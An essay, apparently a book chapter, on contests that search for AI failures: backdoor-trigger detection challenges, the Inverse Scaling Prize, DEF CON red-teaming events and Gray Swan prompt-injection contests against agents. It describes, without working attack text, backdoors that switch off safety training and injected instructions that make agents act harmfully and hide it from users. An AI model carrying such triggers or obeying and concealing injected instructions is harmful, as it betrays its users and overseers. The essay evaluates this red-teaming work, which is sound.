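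Competitions to find failures remove much of the conflict between tricks and useful work. A Loebner entrant who spent a month on tricks produced nothing of value outside the contest, but even a simple trick that makes a bank's assistant reveal an account number exposes a real fault. The gibberish test that Weintraub suggested for his own program would be a good entry in a safety competition, although the 1991 Loebner rules prohibited it.

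Paying for failures causes a different problem. Contestants want as many cheap failures as possible, while organisers want to find the important ones.

### Planted faults

Organisers can measure how good a search is by hiding a flaw themselves, as DARPA did with software. In AI models, the hidden flaw is usually a Trojan, also called a backdoor. A model with a Trojan behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger, and then produces an output the attacker chose.

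In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants received language models and the harmful outputs that the organisers had planted, and had to work out the triggers. The organisers scored them in two ways. Recall measured how closely an entrant's phrases matched the planted ones, and a second score measured how often the phrases produced the planted output. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by one of the entrants, gives these results:

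| Method | Recall | Success in producing the output |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | — |
| Three existing methods | 0.105 to 0.131 | 0.030 to 0.056 |
| The entrant's best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Random sentences scored above zero on recall because they happened to share a few words with the triggers. The best run barely beat them, although its phrases produced the planted output almost every time. Many other entrants also had success rates close to 1, but most of the inputs they found were not the ones the organisers had hidden.

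A developer who blocked only the phrases these entrants found would therefore leave most of the original triggers in place. The contest would have looked very successful if the organisers had scored only whether a phrase worked. Another participant's paper, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), questions whether anyone can recover a trigger from the output alone, and suggests the organisers may have made the task easier than it could have been.

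Entrants did better in a 2024 contest to find backdoors that switch off a chatbot's safety training. *Competition Report* (2024) lists twelve teams' results for the first model, on a scale where lower scores mean a more effective trigger. The model scored 2.7 with no trigger and −12.0 with the planted one. The best team reached −7.0, about two-thirds of the way from the first score to the second. One team's trigger scored slightly worse than no trigger. The report prints the teams' triggers, so other researchers can study them.

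Planted flaws give an estimate of *d* only for flaws of the same kind. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) tested existing detectors on 140 models from TrojAI, another backdoor competition. Half the models had backdoors, and every detector caught roughly 70 per cent or more of those. The researchers then planted their own backdoors and varied how intensively they trained them into the models. In 12 of 18 settings, both gentler and more aggressive training made the backdoors harder to detect. One detector caught almost none of the backdoors in one group of models, even with moderate training. Entrants who study how the organisers plant flaws can therefore do well in the contest with a detector that would miss a real attacker's backdoors.

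### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually improve as developers make them larger and train them on more text. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse, since such tasks might reveal a fault in the models' training. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, who ran the contest, describe it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023).

Each entry consisted of at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Reviewers awarded prizes according to how strong and important the results were.

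Two checks made the contest harder to exploit. An entrant could have picked questions that the larger GPT-3 models happened to get wrong, so the organisers also ran every task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. An entrant could also have swapped the right and wrong answers to a set of easy questions, which would make better models score worse. The organisers therefore paid people to answer at least 50 questions from each winning task, and their answers matched the entrant's at least 98 per cent of the time.

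The contest received 99 entries in two rounds. The follow-up study *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* counts over eighty different entries, probably because entrants could improve a first-round entry and resubmit it. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, but no second or grand prizes, because no task met their criteria. At the advertised rates, they paid $55,000 of a possible $250,000. Loebner's $100,000 prize also went unclaimed, but his rules required somebody to win the bronze medal every year.

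One winning task asked models to repeat a sentence exactly, including its typing error, and larger models corrected the error more often. Another task redefined π as 462 and asked questions that depended on the new value. The larger models seemed to rely more on what they had learned in training and less on the instructions in the prompt.

Some of the trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computing as any model in the contest. On several tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again. The follow-up's explanation is that some tasks contain an easier task that can distract a model. Medium-sized models can do the easy task but not the real one, so they score worse than small models, which can do neither. On one winning task, performance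 instead improved at first and then declined.

The contest was therefore better at finding failures than at predicting whether they would continue. At least one failure remained, since GPT-4 still corrected a typing error that it should have left alone in an example printed by McKenzie and colleagues. The organisers released the winning tasks under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, which made the follow-up easy.

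*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (April 2026) found that small models beat much larger ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. On those 115, the small models averaged 66 per cent and the large ones 42 per cent. The paper calls the effect very large, but the researchers selected these problems because the small models had done better on them, so some of the gap is probably luck.

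### DEF CON and the $50 bounty

In the White House statement *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called the DEF CON exercise of August 2023 the first public assessment of its kind. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight models over two and a half days. Each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*). Contestants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, or 42 per cent, although the slides give 45.39 per cent.

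Some tasks had fairly clear standards. For example, a false claim about political history had to be one that graders could check on Wikipedia. Other tasks required only "a harmful response" and left the graders to decide what counted. One task was to make a model get a sum wrong, a failure that was already well known.

The contestants also spread their effort unevenly. They held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number, but only 191 about whether a model treats minority and majority groups differently because of overcorrection. Few failures on the second task would therefore be very weak evidence that the models handle it well.

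The results can't rank the models either. According to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not identify the vendors and the systems were not equivalent. Some were research models with little safety training, while others had extra layers of protection. The report's more useful finding is that the most successful strategies looked much like ordinary use, so people with no bad intentions could cause the same failures. The organisers released the conversations for other researchers to use.

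The next year's event tested one model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Entrants had to show that OLMo violated its own documentation, called a model card. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner of the prize for best single submission compares this card to a nutrition label. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400.

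One bad answer rarely proves that a model card is wrong. Suppose a filter stops 95 per cent of harmful requests, according to its model card. A single harmful request getting through is consistent with the expected rate of one in twenty. If 20 out of 100 typical harmful requests get through, the card is almost certainly wrong.

Most entrants were used to ordinary computer security, where one working attack is enough, and they submitted single examples. The panel refused these at first, but to keep entrants interested it introduced a $50 bounty for single examples and a $500 bounty for systematic flaws. Entrants then mass-produced examples of getting past the safety filter, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying for those. One security engineer disliked both the initial refusal and the later decision to stop paying, but he went on to show systematic failures and earned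 $2,350 in total.

McGregor and colleagues think the small bounty was worth having, with limits, because the engineer would otherwise have given up. They recorded every prompt and reply, which kept entrants from reporting only the failures. But the panel included people responsible for OLMo's safety programme, and each report needed something like a small peer review. The panel also found that the event's safety filter was more permissive than expected, so some of the failures came from how the organisers had installed it.

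### Contests with government institutes

The largest recent contests test AI agents and have run on a platform owned by Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sponsored one in March and April 2025 (Gray Swan, 2025). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later contest on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also hide this from the user.

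| | Spring 2025 contest | Contest published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Lowest success rate against a model | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate against a model | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

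Both contests hid the models' names from participants. In 2025 an AI system judged each entry first, and AISI's experts reviewed appeals. For most scenarios in the later contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge then scored its final reply from 0 to 10. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 based on experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. The program is hard to fool, but entrants could submit repeatedly to learn what satisfied the AI judge.

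The first contest's judging may have been too generous. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the researchers applied a stricter AI judge before choosing attacks for a permanent benchmark. It also reports an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent, while Gray Swan's totals give a rate of 3.4 per cent. The difference may arise because the paper bases its rate on user sessions, while Gray Swan counts individual chats.

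The maximum score in 2025 was also too low to separate the best entrants. Five people tied for first place with 924 successes each, and the organisers ranked them by speed. The contest had 44 target behaviours, and 924 is 21 times 44, so each of the five had probably made 21 models fail on every behaviour.

Neither contest's organisers published everything. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on one open model but on none of the closed ones. They gave the complete data to AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. Holding back working attacks is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of the verdicts.

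### Counting the same failure twice

Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, where the same text was used against the same model in the same scenario, so an attack with one word changed still counted as new. They found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. These could be counted as 63 failures or as one serious weakness that many models share.

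Retraining a model on such a collection of attacks may help less than the collection's size suggests. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other failed on 11.

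A gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be luck, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four tests. The researchers think the tools had reused a few tricks in different words. Both tools checked for variety only by comparing wording, and one could pass the check by changing capital letters. Competitors whose prize depends on the number of successes have the same reason to reword what has already worked.

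### Advertising a low failure count

A developer whose model has the lowest rate of successful attacks in such a contest will want to mention it. The comparison can be fair, since participants attacked all the models under the same rules and did not know which was which. Dziemian and colleagues found that most models had 130 to 160 attackers each, and that the number of attackers did not explain the rates.

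The rate does not measure safety, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 per cent is per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results, or 35 per cent. Successes against every model also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

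Contest participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the rates may be too high for attackers who know less. Some attacks that worked once failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. However, a real attacker may be more skilled or more patient than a contestant competing for a share of $40,000. Schneier made a similar point about money in 1998, when a good cryptographer cost at least $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize paid for only two weeks' work.

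A falling rate of successful attacks from one contest to the next is also hard to interpret. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports on a contest that ran until early November 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models had become substantially more robust since 2024, when a clever attacker could usually defeat the best ones within about a day. But attacks on agents also require more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to try them. Both changes would reduce the number of successful attacks, but only the greater robustness makes people safer.

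Developers can also keep poor results quiet. Seven of the 22 models in the 2025 contest remained anonymous at their developers' request, and none of the seven was among the eight most robust. Some of the models had not yet been released, which is an innocent reason for secrecy, but the public is still less likely to learn which models did badly than which did well.

A better advertisement would describe the search for failures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which the research group FAR.AI published in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards reliably. That cost is more useful to a buyer than a failure rate. Of the four models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for less than $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried, but other attacks might succeed.

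### Why the contests are still worth running

Schneier himself offered $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, a cipher he had helped design. Everyone could read the full design, and any useful result could win, even if it did not break the cipher. He thought a contest could reward good research, but that people should base their trust in a cipher on years of analysis, whether or not there had been a contest.

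A successful attack on an AI system is also informative even if the rest of the search was weak, because it shows a developer something to fix. The two Gray Swan contests paid about $3 and $5 in prize money per success, though many of the successes were near-duplicates and the organisers had other costs. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers do, and that people competing to find new attacks give a better idea of how defences will hold up than a fixed list of old attacks.

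The findings are useful only if somebody acts on them. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* praises the 2024 DEF CON event for its rigour but asks how companies make sure red-teaming prevents harm. At that event, a successful report led to a change in OLMo's documentation, which warns users about the flaw but does not fix it.

Public contests also bring in people whom a company would not think to ask. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers of the 2023 event, argues in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that the public brings more varied perspectives than a typical professional team. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) make a similar case in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* for a contest on image generators. The contest's second round sought participants in sub-Saharan Africa to find rare problems that standard tests might overlook. The top performer on Gray Swan's original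 platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for getting models to break their rules.
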